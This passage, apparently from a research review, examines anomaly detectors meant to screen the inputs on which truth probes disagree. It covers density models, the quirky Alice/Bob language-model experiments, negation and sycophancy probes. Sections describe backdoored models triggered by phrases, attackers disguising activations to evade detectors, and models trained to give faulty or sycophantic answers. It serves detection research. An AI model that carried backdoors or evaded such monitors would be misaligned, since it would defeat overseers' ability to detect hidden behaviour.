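A single Gaussian is a crude description of activations, but experiments on images suggest that a better density model may not detect anomalies better. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. The model therefore assigned much higher density to the house numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on.

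Two other types of generative model showed the same error, and averaging five flows hardly changed the result. For the simplest version of the flow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the error to the spread of the data. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average, so they sit inside the region that the photographs cover. Making images grayer, which reduces their spread, raised their density further. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the photographs.

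The flow that Johnston and colleagues trained on activations is the same type of model, but the image results may not transfer directly because activations differ from pixels. The same geometry does appear in the Gaussian example above. Suppose an activation has the same gap of 4 but lies half as far from the mean as usual in every other direction. Its squared distance is 64 + 4,095/4, or about 1,088. A screen that flags only large distances would rate this activation as far more normal than ordinary text, although ordinary text practically never produces anything like it.

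Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a repair: a typicality test that flags a batch of inputs if its average log density is too low or too high. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches of them. It falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary batches.

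The test did less well with flows trained on other image collections. With a flow trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied photograph collection, it flagged 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped so closely that the test could not distinguish them. Each batch also came from a single collection, whereas a search for splitting inputs would probably return a mix of artifacts and meaningful cases.

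A typicality test would flag the activation at 1,088, which is far below the ordinary range. It would miss an activation whose gap contributes 64 and whose other directions contribute 4,032, because the total is 4,096, exactly the ordinary average. An optimiser designed with the test in mind could search for such a point, and a meaningful question might produce one by chance.

Later work has explained more of the failure but has not fixed it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can assign high density to foreign data yet almost never generate it, because the high-density region has so little volume. This would also explain why the problem arises when the foreign data is simpler than the training data. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the failure as unresolved.

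### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density model can change which activations it ranks as most anomalous when the coordinates change, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when volumes change. If an invertible function re-expresses each activation in new coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by how much the function expands volume there, which is the correction that normalising flows make. Suppose activation P has a density of 0.4 and activation Q a density of 0.1. A function that expands volume tenfold around P and leaves it unchanged around Q gives them densities of 0.04 and 0.1. P then replaces Q as the more anomalous of the two, even though the function is reversible and so loses no information.

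Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. One change of coordinates gives every point the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can pick out anything. Another gives each point any chosen density, under mild conditions. They also show that fixing the overall distribution, for instance by requiring a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can preserve the Gaussian but swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly.

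Even if nobody scrambles a language model's activations to fool a density model, the model's own layers could change how texts rank by density. Rotating or rescaling the axes multiplies every density by the same factor and keeps the ranking, but the steps from one layer to the next are not linear. A perfect density model at layer 15 could rank two texts one way and a perfect one at layer 20 the other way, even if both layers held the same information. The theorem doesn't show that this happens often, only that good density estimation can't rule it out. Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as how to split text into tokens create a similar problem for discrete data, so perplexity would be affected too.

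Their proofs assume that the density is above zero everywhere. This matters for off-manifold artifacts, which lie where there is no ordinary text. If the density there is exactly zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would flag every artifact. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* takes this view, assuming that normal and foreign data don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise in the data makes the two overlap, and that real density models spread some probability over the whole space. Even if the density is exactly zero, a perfect model would also flag meaningful questions in regions that the reference texts never reach, so a screen could not separate them from artifacts this way.

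Ratios of densities don't depend on the coordinates. If p is the reference density and p_bg is the density of some background distribution, changing the coordinates multiplies both by the same factor at any given point, so p/p_bg doesn't change. If the background density is 0.2 at both P and Q before the stretching, their ratios are 2 and 0.5 before and after it. But someone has to specify the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

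For truth probes, this tradeoff may be worthwhile. Researchers could run an optimiser on unrelated probes, collect strings that are plainly meaningless, and use their activations as the background. A question about medicine would then score high only if it resembled those strings more than the reference texts. The offline detector that compares two Gaussians already uses a ratio of this kind, but its background is the whole batch of search results, including any meaningful cases.

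### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a broader critique, mainly of detectors built on image classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Users of such a detector want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance measures only how far its features are from those seen in training, and an input can meet one condition without the other. For example, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks. This task didn't require learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so dogs produced nearly the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

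They separate two sources of error. Sometimes the features don't contain the difference between normal and foreign inputs. They measured this by training a linear classifier on both kinds of features, although a real detector wouldn't have the foreign ones. Even this classifier made mistakes on difficult image collections. At other times the features do contain the difference, but irrelevant directions obscure it. Using the foreign data to choose the best number of principal components raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. The best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so researchers can't choose them in advance.

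The second error is the dilution in the earlier calculation, where 4,095 irrelevant directions hid an eight-standard-deviation split. Researchers who compare truth probes have the advantage of knowing that v is relevant. But artifacts and meaningful cases both move along v, so knowing the direction doesn't help to tell them apart.

Li, Lu and colleagues extend the argument to density models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is foreign depends on p(x | foreign)/p(x), and p(x) alone gives no information about this ratio in general. In their simplest example, normal data follows a Gaussian centered at 0 and foreign data follows one centered at 2. The model that best fits the normal data, also centered at 0, gives a foreign point at 0.5 a higher density than a normal point at −1. A model centered far to the left fits the normal data very badly but detects foreign points better,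 because its density falls steadily towards the foreign side. Similarly, with image features, detection steadily improved as they made a Gaussian model's covariance less accurate by moving it towards equal variance in every direction.

Larger models only partly solve the problem. In a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% of the error on a hard test was still due to features that didn't contain the difference. A language model trained on broad text should have richer features than a classifier of three objects, so the cat-and-dog failure may be milder there, but it can still occur. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested BERT and two similar models on plausible sentences and implausible ones, such as those in which a customer serves a waitress. The implausible sentences didn't get higher Gaussian scores at any intermediate layer, even though the models could tell the two kinds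 apart about as well as they could detect other anomalies. A distance can therefore react to rare words, as noted earlier, and still miss a difference in meaning.

There appears to be no published rebuttal of the critique. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) presents his work as complementary to it. He examined a detector that switches off parts of a model's attention and records how its internal representation shifts. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies used these shifts to distinguish anomalous from normal inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to normal data matched this performance. This suggests that the information is often present but that detectors lack examples of the anomaly. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its settings involve recognising document types, topics and objects, so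 it provides little direct evidence about truth probes.

Balachandran also traced one failure to a mistake in the test. A detector meant to flag office memos as anomalies scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because its reference set contained memos. When he removed them and retrained the underlying model, the score rose to 0.911. A truth-probe screen could likewise miss spam and garbled characters if its reference set is a broad sample of web text that already contains them.

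Labelled examples have limits too. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as foreign but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A screen trained on one optimiser's artifacts could likewise miss those of another.

Li, Lu and colleagues want to know whether a text came from a different distribution. Even a detector that could determine this without error would not show whether a split between probes reflects a difference in meaning. It would correctly flag the string of odd characters, and would also flag the question that people get wrong, since the reference set contains nothing like it.

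### New reasoning as an anomaly

Mechanistic anomaly detection seems to avoid this problem because it concerns why a model produced an output rather than how strange the input is. A text on a new topic should pass if the model processes it in the usual way. The method has difficulty when the model processes a text in a new but correct way.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) formally defines the detection problem. A defender has a trusted set on which the model behaves normally, and must decide whether a new output comes from mechanisms consistent with that set or from anomalous ones absent from it. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how much two inputs depend on the same model parameters. Suppose the trusted statements are all about cities, and the model judges them by recalling facts. It then judges a new statement, that 4,817 plus 2,956 is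 7,773, by doing the addition. The answer is right and the reasoning is sound, but the mechanism is anomalous by this definition because the trusted set contains no addition.

One can defend the method by describing reasons more broadly. Recall and addition are both ways of working out whether a statement is true, so a screen that used this description would pass the sum. But someone has to choose a description broad enough to avoid false alarms on unfamiliar methods of reasoning and narrow enough to exclude artifacts. One option might be to accept a split if the scores moved because the model represented something different about the statement. To apply that rule, researchers would have to recognise such a change inside the model, which is close to the problem that led them to train truth probes.

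Current tools don't settle what counts as one mechanism, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the approach requires confidence about this. Methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, whereas mechanisms belong to the network's parameters. In an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the problem at ARC, Filan (2023) described relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behavior as one of the core problems. Christiano's example of a clever defense against a thief illustrates this problem.

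In practice, an activation anomaly detector may measure distance on a short list of probe outputs instead of the full activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) collects a truth probe's output at every layer and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the resulting list. A version for splitting inputs could list the gap between two candidate probes at each layer. With 32 layers, the squared distance for ordinary inputs would average 32, with a standard deviation of 8. A gap of eight standard deviations at one layer would add about 64, or eight times the normal spread of the squared distance. With so few dimensions, the rise would no longer be lost in ordinary variation, so the detector would flag nearly every large split, including the meaningful ones.

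Looking at reasons may still reduce some false alarms. A distance-based screen tends to flag unfamiliar vocabulary and topics, while a good mechanistic screen could let these pass when the model handles them in a familiar way. It would instead raise false alarms on texts that require unfamiliar reasoning, which likely include the questions in Burns's example that only a stronger-than-human model can judge.

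## Experiments with planted behaviour: quirky language models

Researchers can't work out from theory how often a detector will flag unfamiliar reasoning in an actual language model. To measure this, they need a model that reaches some of its answers in an unusual way, and they need to know which answers those are. One solution is to train the unusual behaviour into the model on purpose.

### Two characters, two ways of answering

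*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Alex Mallen and colleagues, fine-tuned (briefly trained further) existing language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a fixed faulty rule if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which makes him right about Paris and wrong about New York. In arithmetic, he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

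A model that has learned both ways of answering is "quirky". Mallen and colleagues trained 96 of them, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, counting questions about smaller cities and sums with larger numbers as harder. For longer texts, they measured difficulty by the average error of a family of other language models. They labelled the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard.

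The detector, which used the Mahalanobis distance on a list of probe outputs, was fitted only to Alice's easy questions and then tested on distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy answers. The detector's average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how the probes were trained.

The design also produces truth probes that disagree. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on these prompts might track either. In Bob's prompts, the two answers differ whenever his rule gives the wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues found that probes reading middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while some probes reading later layers tracked the model's output.

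The questions that Bob gets wrong are therefore splitting inputs, and a screen for truth probes should keep them because the split has a clear meaning. A high AUROC is usually read as a success, but it is a drawback for this purpose. At an AUROC of 0.95, researchers who dropped the highest-scoring inputs would mostly drop Bob's questions, including the ones most worth labelling.

### Reading the name

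The test was flawed because every prompt in the detector's reference set contained the word "Alice" and none of the anomalous prompts did. A detector could get a perfect score just by detecting the name in the activations, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The results on three datasets hint that this happened. The models hardly behaved differently for Bob on state capitals, book authors and SciQ (science questions), but the detectors still scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

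Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available language models, on all 32 names. The trusted data for the detectors consisted of questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data consisted of questions above the 75th percentile, with the other twelve names of each kind.

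With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition (addition that wraps around to zero at 113), and much worse on many of them. The original detector's accuracy also fell significantly, although EleutherAI had expected it to handle the extra names, since names shouldn't affect a good truth probe.

Extra names may not fully solve the problem. To choose a rule, the model has to work out which group a name belongs to, so its activations probably still contain a signal for "Bob-like name". Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, but the local outlier factor still separated the two groups of prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. There was little faulty reasoning to detect, so it was probably detecting the names.

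Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and questions where they differ. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. These scores fit a detector that responds to the names, but they also fit one that responds to the use of the faulty rule, even when the rule happens to give the right answer. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

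### Results for Mistral and Llama

The table shows mean AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues. Only quantum entropy also used the unlabelled test batch.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution patching | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Local outlier factor on probe shift | 0.852 | 0.737 |
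| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. The next table gives the local outlier factor's results, combined across layers. NLI is natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In Population, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and Bob says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries.

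| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Model that did not learn the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | Mistral |
| Squaring | no result | 0.915 | |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583 | Llama |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.572 | Llama |
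| NLI | 0.513 | 0.558 | Llama |

Detection scores for Llama are close to perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on everything else. However, three of the low scores are weak evidence about the detector. EleutherAI measured how much better a model predicted each character's answers when the prompt contained that character's name, and took the smaller of the two figures. For Llama, that figure was below zero on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, so at least one character was not behaving as intended. A detector can't find faulty reasoning that the model never learned, so only Population and Sentiment count as detector failures on Llama.

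Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded combinations of model and dataset where the model hadn't learned the planted behavior. Llama failed to learn it on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere. (Their methods section lists Authors instead of NLI, but their results section and EleutherAI's update both give NLI.) Yet Llama's average of 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance equals the mean of all ten datasets in their appendix, including these three. Without them, the average rises to 0.857. That figure combines a mean of 0.993 on arithmetic with 0.516 on Population and Sentiment, so it doesn't describe a typical dataset either.

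On the population questions, the local outlier factor scored 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama, even though the questions and the faulty rule were the same. A screen that drops inputs with high anomaly scores would therefore remove many of Bob's population questions if the truth probes used Mistral's activations, but would treat them much like Alice's if the probes used Llama's. Researchers could not assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one model applies to another.

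Llama is the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite earlier work in which detection was easier in larger models. Mallen and colleagues saw no significant variation across their eight models, although they used the easier test with two names.

All of Bob's questions in a dataset are anomalous for the same reason, which favors offline detectors. EleutherAI points out that this advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples. Even with access to the batch, the Gaussian mixture averaged 0.778 on Mistral, below the plain Mahalanobis distance.

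Combining layers also made a large difference in some tests. On Population, the Mahalanobis distance on single layers of Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.635, but combining all the layers gave 1.000. A screen that scores only the layer used by the truth probes might behave very differently from the detectors in these experiments. EleutherAI also reports results for the best single layer, but it chose that layer by comparing AUROCs on the test data, which requires labelled anomalies.

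### Density under a model trained in advance

EleutherAI also tested two normalising flows, which it had already trained on activations from the base version of Llama 3.1. Using the flows' density as the anomaly score gave an average AUROC of only 0.581. Mahalanobis distance from the trusted questions scored 0.737 on the flows' outputs, almost the same as the 0.741 it scored on untransformed activations.

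The density compares an activation with a distribution fixed in advance, while the Mahalanobis distance estimates a new mean and covariance from the trusted data. EleutherAI suspected that either the fine-tuning or the format of the prompts had moved the activations away from the fixed distribution. If the activations for every prompt have moved, an ordinary question can look as unusual as an anomalous one. On addition, the density scored 0.489 and the distance 0.999.

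The density did much better on multiplication (0.882) and squaring (1.000), but its poor result elsewhere is a reason for caution about training one large density model and reusing it. Truth probes are often used on fine-tuned models, and a screen based on the original model might need fresh reference data to correct for the changes from fine-tuning.

### Why most detectors agreed

Johnston and colleagues found that most of their detectors succeeded and failed in the same places. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of unseen sparse-autoencoder features. Running several of these detectors and keeping an input when at least one classifies it as normal would therefore add little protection against false alarms.

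Attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head contributed to the answer, was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. It sometimes worked where activations gave almost no signal. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations. On Sentiment with Llama, probe shift reached 0.741, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. But EleutherAI did not get better results by combining the two. On Mistral, joining attributions and activations into one list gave an average score of 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. The Mahalanobis distance on activations alone scored 0.871 on the same tests.

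The success of the activation-based detectors depended mainly on how far apart the two characters' activations were. EleutherAI measured this separation as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

where the μs are the mean activations for the two characters on the test questions, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations, summed over every dimension. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception.

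A rough calculation, not taken from either publication, gives a similar pattern. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, with a variance of 1 in every direction for each character. If S is 0.01, the two means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier trained on examples from both characters would separate them almost perfectly. A Mahalanobis distance from Alice's mean would have an AUROC of only about 0.63, because the shift adds just 41 to a squared distance that already averages 4,096. If S is 0.1, the means are about 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Real activations have very unequal variances, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a chance-level score needn't mean the model represents the two characters in the same way.

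Researchers can't use S to predict whether a detector will work on unknown anomalies, because computing S requires knowing which questions are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need those labels, but the total variance of the model's output scores explained only about 21% of the variation in S.

EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging and lowered the work's priority, at least until someone had a substantially new approach. It reasoned that Llama was still clearly quirky, so a model could develop important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect. Llama had not learned the intended behavior on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, which weakens this argument. The failures on Population and Sentiment still support it, as do the activation-based detectors' poor results for NLI on Mistral.

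Missing a Bob question isn't necessarily a loss for a truth-probe screen, because the question is a meaningful input and stays in the pool. It is more worrying that how the screen treats the question depends on the model, the topic and the separation between activations, none of which shows whether the split is meaningful.

### False alarms on hard questions

The AUROCs in these experiments measure how well the detector separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They don't measure how many of Alice's hard questions a screen would flag, because that depends on the threshold. In practice, researchers would have to set the threshold using easy questions. Mallen and colleagues note in a footnote that this may be difficult if the detector is also meant to treat truthful answers to hard questions as normal.

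The Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions shows how serious the problem could be. Easy questions have an average squared distance of 4,096, and the 99th percentile is about 4,310. Suppose hard questions lie 20 standard deviations away from easy ones in one direction, and Bob's faulty rule adds another 20 in a different direction. Alice's hard questions then average 4,496 and Bob's average 4,896. The AUROC between these groups is above 0.99, but a threshold at 4,310 would also flag about 97% of Alice's hard questions, although she answers them correctly and in the normal way.

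There is some evidence that hard questions shift activations. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations on the Population dataset along their top principal components. The first component separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the second substantially separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. EleutherAI suggested that the second component might track the logarithm of a city's population, which the dataset uses to define difficulty.

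The plot may exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because part of the shift could come from a change of answer. Alice's easy Population questions are about large cities, so the answer is always "yes", and her hard ones are about small cities, so the answer is always "no". Either way, a detector fitted to the easy questions would score normal hard questions as unusual. On Sentiment, the same layer showed no visible separation between easy and hard questions. A threshold might carry over better there, but Alice's and Bob's questions didn't separate either.

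SciQ has a similar imbalance. The answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the local outlier factor on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.296, so it usually gave Alice's correct answers higher anomaly scores than Bob's wrong ones. This is probably because Bob's wrong "true" resembles the trusted data, while Alice's correct "false" does not.

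Reversed labels don't always have this effect. Population has the same problem, but the detectors on Mistral still ranked Bob's questions as more anomalous. Johnston and colleagues suggest only that the reversal may contribute to the poor results on SciQ. Researchers building a truth-probe screen could avoid this mistake by including equal numbers of true and false statements in the reference set. Properties that they haven't thought of or can't measure would be harder to balance.

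Researchers could avoid setting a threshold on easy questions by ranking the inputs that a search returns and dropping, say, the highest-scoring tenth. If all the inputs are about equally hard, the shift from easy to hard affects them equally and matters less. But researchers would have to guess what share of the inputs are artifacts, and in a batch of mixed difficulty the hardest questions would still be more likely to be dropped. No published result gives the share of Alice's hard questions that would exceed a threshold set on her easy ones. Mallen and colleagues released their models, data and code, so someone could measure it.

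### Ordinary prompts and later tests

All the prompts were ordinary questions. Bob's were as fluent as Alice's, and both models were fine-tuned on similar ones. Nobody searched for inputs that would make two probes disagree, so the test contained no off-manifold artifacts. How well a detector separates Bob from Alice may therefore not predict whether it would catch an artifact such as a string of odd characters. The results are mainly useful for measuring how detectors treat a planted but meaningful difference.

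No one appears to have published a replication of the detector tests. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models for a different task, recovering correct answers from a model's internal state. It describes the data as 1,200 factual questions with models trained to answer incorrectly, which is a poor match for the original datasets and their two characters.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests its method mostly on a different kind of planted behavior, backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, makes it do what an attacker wants. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, it records how well the model still predicts its original answer to the new input and how well it predicts the answers to the trusted examples. If these measurements rise and fall together, the same parts of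 the network probably produce the answers to both. If they don't, the input gets a high anomaly score.

In language models, this method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. It also worked on models whose activations an attacker had disguised, where detectors based on activations failed.

The theory behind the method gives less reason for optimism about unfamiliar reasoning. A hidden backdoor must not disturb the model's normal answers, so it has to depend on parameter changes that barely affect the trusted examples. The method looks for this kind of dependence, but a legitimate skill that the trusted examples don't use, such as the addition in the earlier example, could show it too.

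## Truth probes on ordinary and reworded text

Researchers trained the quirky models to give odd answers, but truth probes can also disagree on models without that training. Some disagreements probably come from garbled or translated wording, while others occur on plain statements of fact. A screen for unfamiliar text would work best if odd wording caused the meaningless disagreements and plain statements caused the meaningful ones. Tests of truth probes only partly fit this pattern.

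### Typos, reordered clauses and translations

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether ten language models still separate true statements from false ones when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They added typos or stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reordered clauses the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered dataset was. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity was higher when a text's six-token sequences were rarer in that data (the correlation between perplexity and frequency was −0.69).

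Three methods of telling true statements from false ones were tested with Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False dataset, a collection of simple statements about cities, animals and other topics. Two are probes that read the model's activations, one linear and the other a small neural network. The third asks the model whether the statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original text and got worse as perplexity rose. The fitted lines had slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the direct question.

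The table gives slopes for the neural-network probe. MMLU contains exam questions, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA requires some reasoning.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
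| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models and datasets, but they don't measure how much a typo lowers AUROC. The paper's conclusion that truth representations degrade in every model also fits Llama and OLMo better than Gemma-3, whose slopes on MMLU are slightly positive, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes. A slope near zero can also mean that a probe was already inaccurate before the text was changed, which is why Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes.

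The researchers trained a new probe on each altered dataset and tested it on other statements with the same alteration. Because each probe had seen that kind of alteration, such as typos, in training, they attribute the decline to the model's representation of truth rather than to the probes. However, they always read the layer that had worked best on the original text, so truth may have been easier to read at another layer.

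The experiment didn't test whether two probes disagree on altered text, but a rough calculation suggests that they would. If two probes are each right about 95% of statements and make independent errors, they disagree on 9.5% of them. At 75% accuracy they disagree on 37.5%, and at chance on half. Probes that read the same activations will share many errors, so the real figures should be lower. Still, a weaker truth signal allows more disagreements that don't reflect a difference in meaning. If neither probe detects any truth signal in a garbled text, labelling that text is as likely to rule out the right probe as the wrong one.

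For typos, punctuation changes and reordered clauses, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. A screen that drops the least familiar wording would therefore drop the text that probes classify least reliably. Translation lowered AUROC more sharply but did not measurably raise perplexity, so a perplexity check would miss the French and Spanish sentences. A detector fitted to activations from English text might catch them, but it might also flag a French sentence on which probes disagree for a good reason.

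Perplexity also poorly predicted which topics' probes would stay accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, high-school US history questions had an average perplexity of 6.34 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering questions had a perplexity of 19.29 and a slope of only −0.20. The history questions were also more than ten times as long, and the engineering probe started at an AUROC of only 0.64, so familiarity isn't the only difference. But a perplexity threshold would flag the engineering questions first, even though their slope was much shallower.

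### Sentences with "not"

Haller and colleagues also negated statements, which reverses their correct true/false labels. Both activation-based probes did as well on the negated dataset as on the original, and perplexity did not change.

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already reported that truth probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did not generalize from the statements in their training data to negated versions of them. The early-layer reversals that Poulis and colleagues found are the same failure. Their probes, trained on affirmative statements about cities, were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A probe that responds only to whether a city and a country belong together would behave like this. Probes in the middle layers, trained on the same affirmative statements,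 worked on both kinds.

Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions. A general direction separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", while a second direction separates them but reverses the labels for negated sentences. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant.

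This makes the negation result in Haller's experiment less reassuring. The probes were trained on negated statements, so they could have used the second direction with its sign reversed and still scored well. The transfer from affirmative to negated sentences in the middle layers is better evidence that the model represents truth itself.

"The city of Paris is not in Australia" is close to an ideal splitting input for choosing between probes. It is short, fluent and easy to label, and it separates a probe that tracks truth from one that matches cities with countries. A perplexity check would probably keep it, but an activation-based detector might reject it if its reference set contains no sentences with "not", since that one word could shift the activation at the full stop.

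### Probes that learned different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five basic datasets covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and two others covered lying. In the sycophancy dataset, the model changes its answer to an exam question after a user who claims expertise states a different one. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as a lie.

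Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and probes trained on the five basic datasets transferred well to one another. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored only about 0.28 on the basic datasets. Its unusual labels help explain why this is below chance. A probe that learned only literal truth from them would rank ordinary statements backwards and score close to 0, while one that learned something unrelated to truth would score about 0.5. The score of 0.28 suggests a mixture of the two, although the experiment did not set out to measure this.

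This probe and one trained on ordinary facts would often give opposite labels to "Paris is the capital of France". The labels differ on this very familiar sentence because of what the two probes learned.

The sycophancy results are closer to Burns's example of "what a human would say" and "what the model believes", because the sycophantic answer matches the user's view. A probe trained on four of the basic datasets scored 0.62 on sycophancy in the chat model and 0.74 in the base model, the version before chat training. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth inside the model. So two probes that agree on a base model could disagree on its chat version.

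A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so more varied training data can remove many splits between probes before anyone searches for new inputs. It may still leave several candidate directions, since Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular ones that worked across all the domains.

They also found a way to predict how well a probe will transfer, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

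cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' sums on the test text. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. In the earlier toy model, probe A has weights (1, 0) and probe B has weights (1, 1). The ordinary cosine between these weights is 0.71, but the probes' sums have a correlation of 0.97 on ordinary statements because y hardly varies there.

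Burns's reply about Roger's twenty perpendicular probes is plausible for the same reason. Researchers can compute the correlation without labels, so they could scan large collections of ordinary text for topics on which their candidate probes disagree before looking for artificial inputs.

### Truth or compliance

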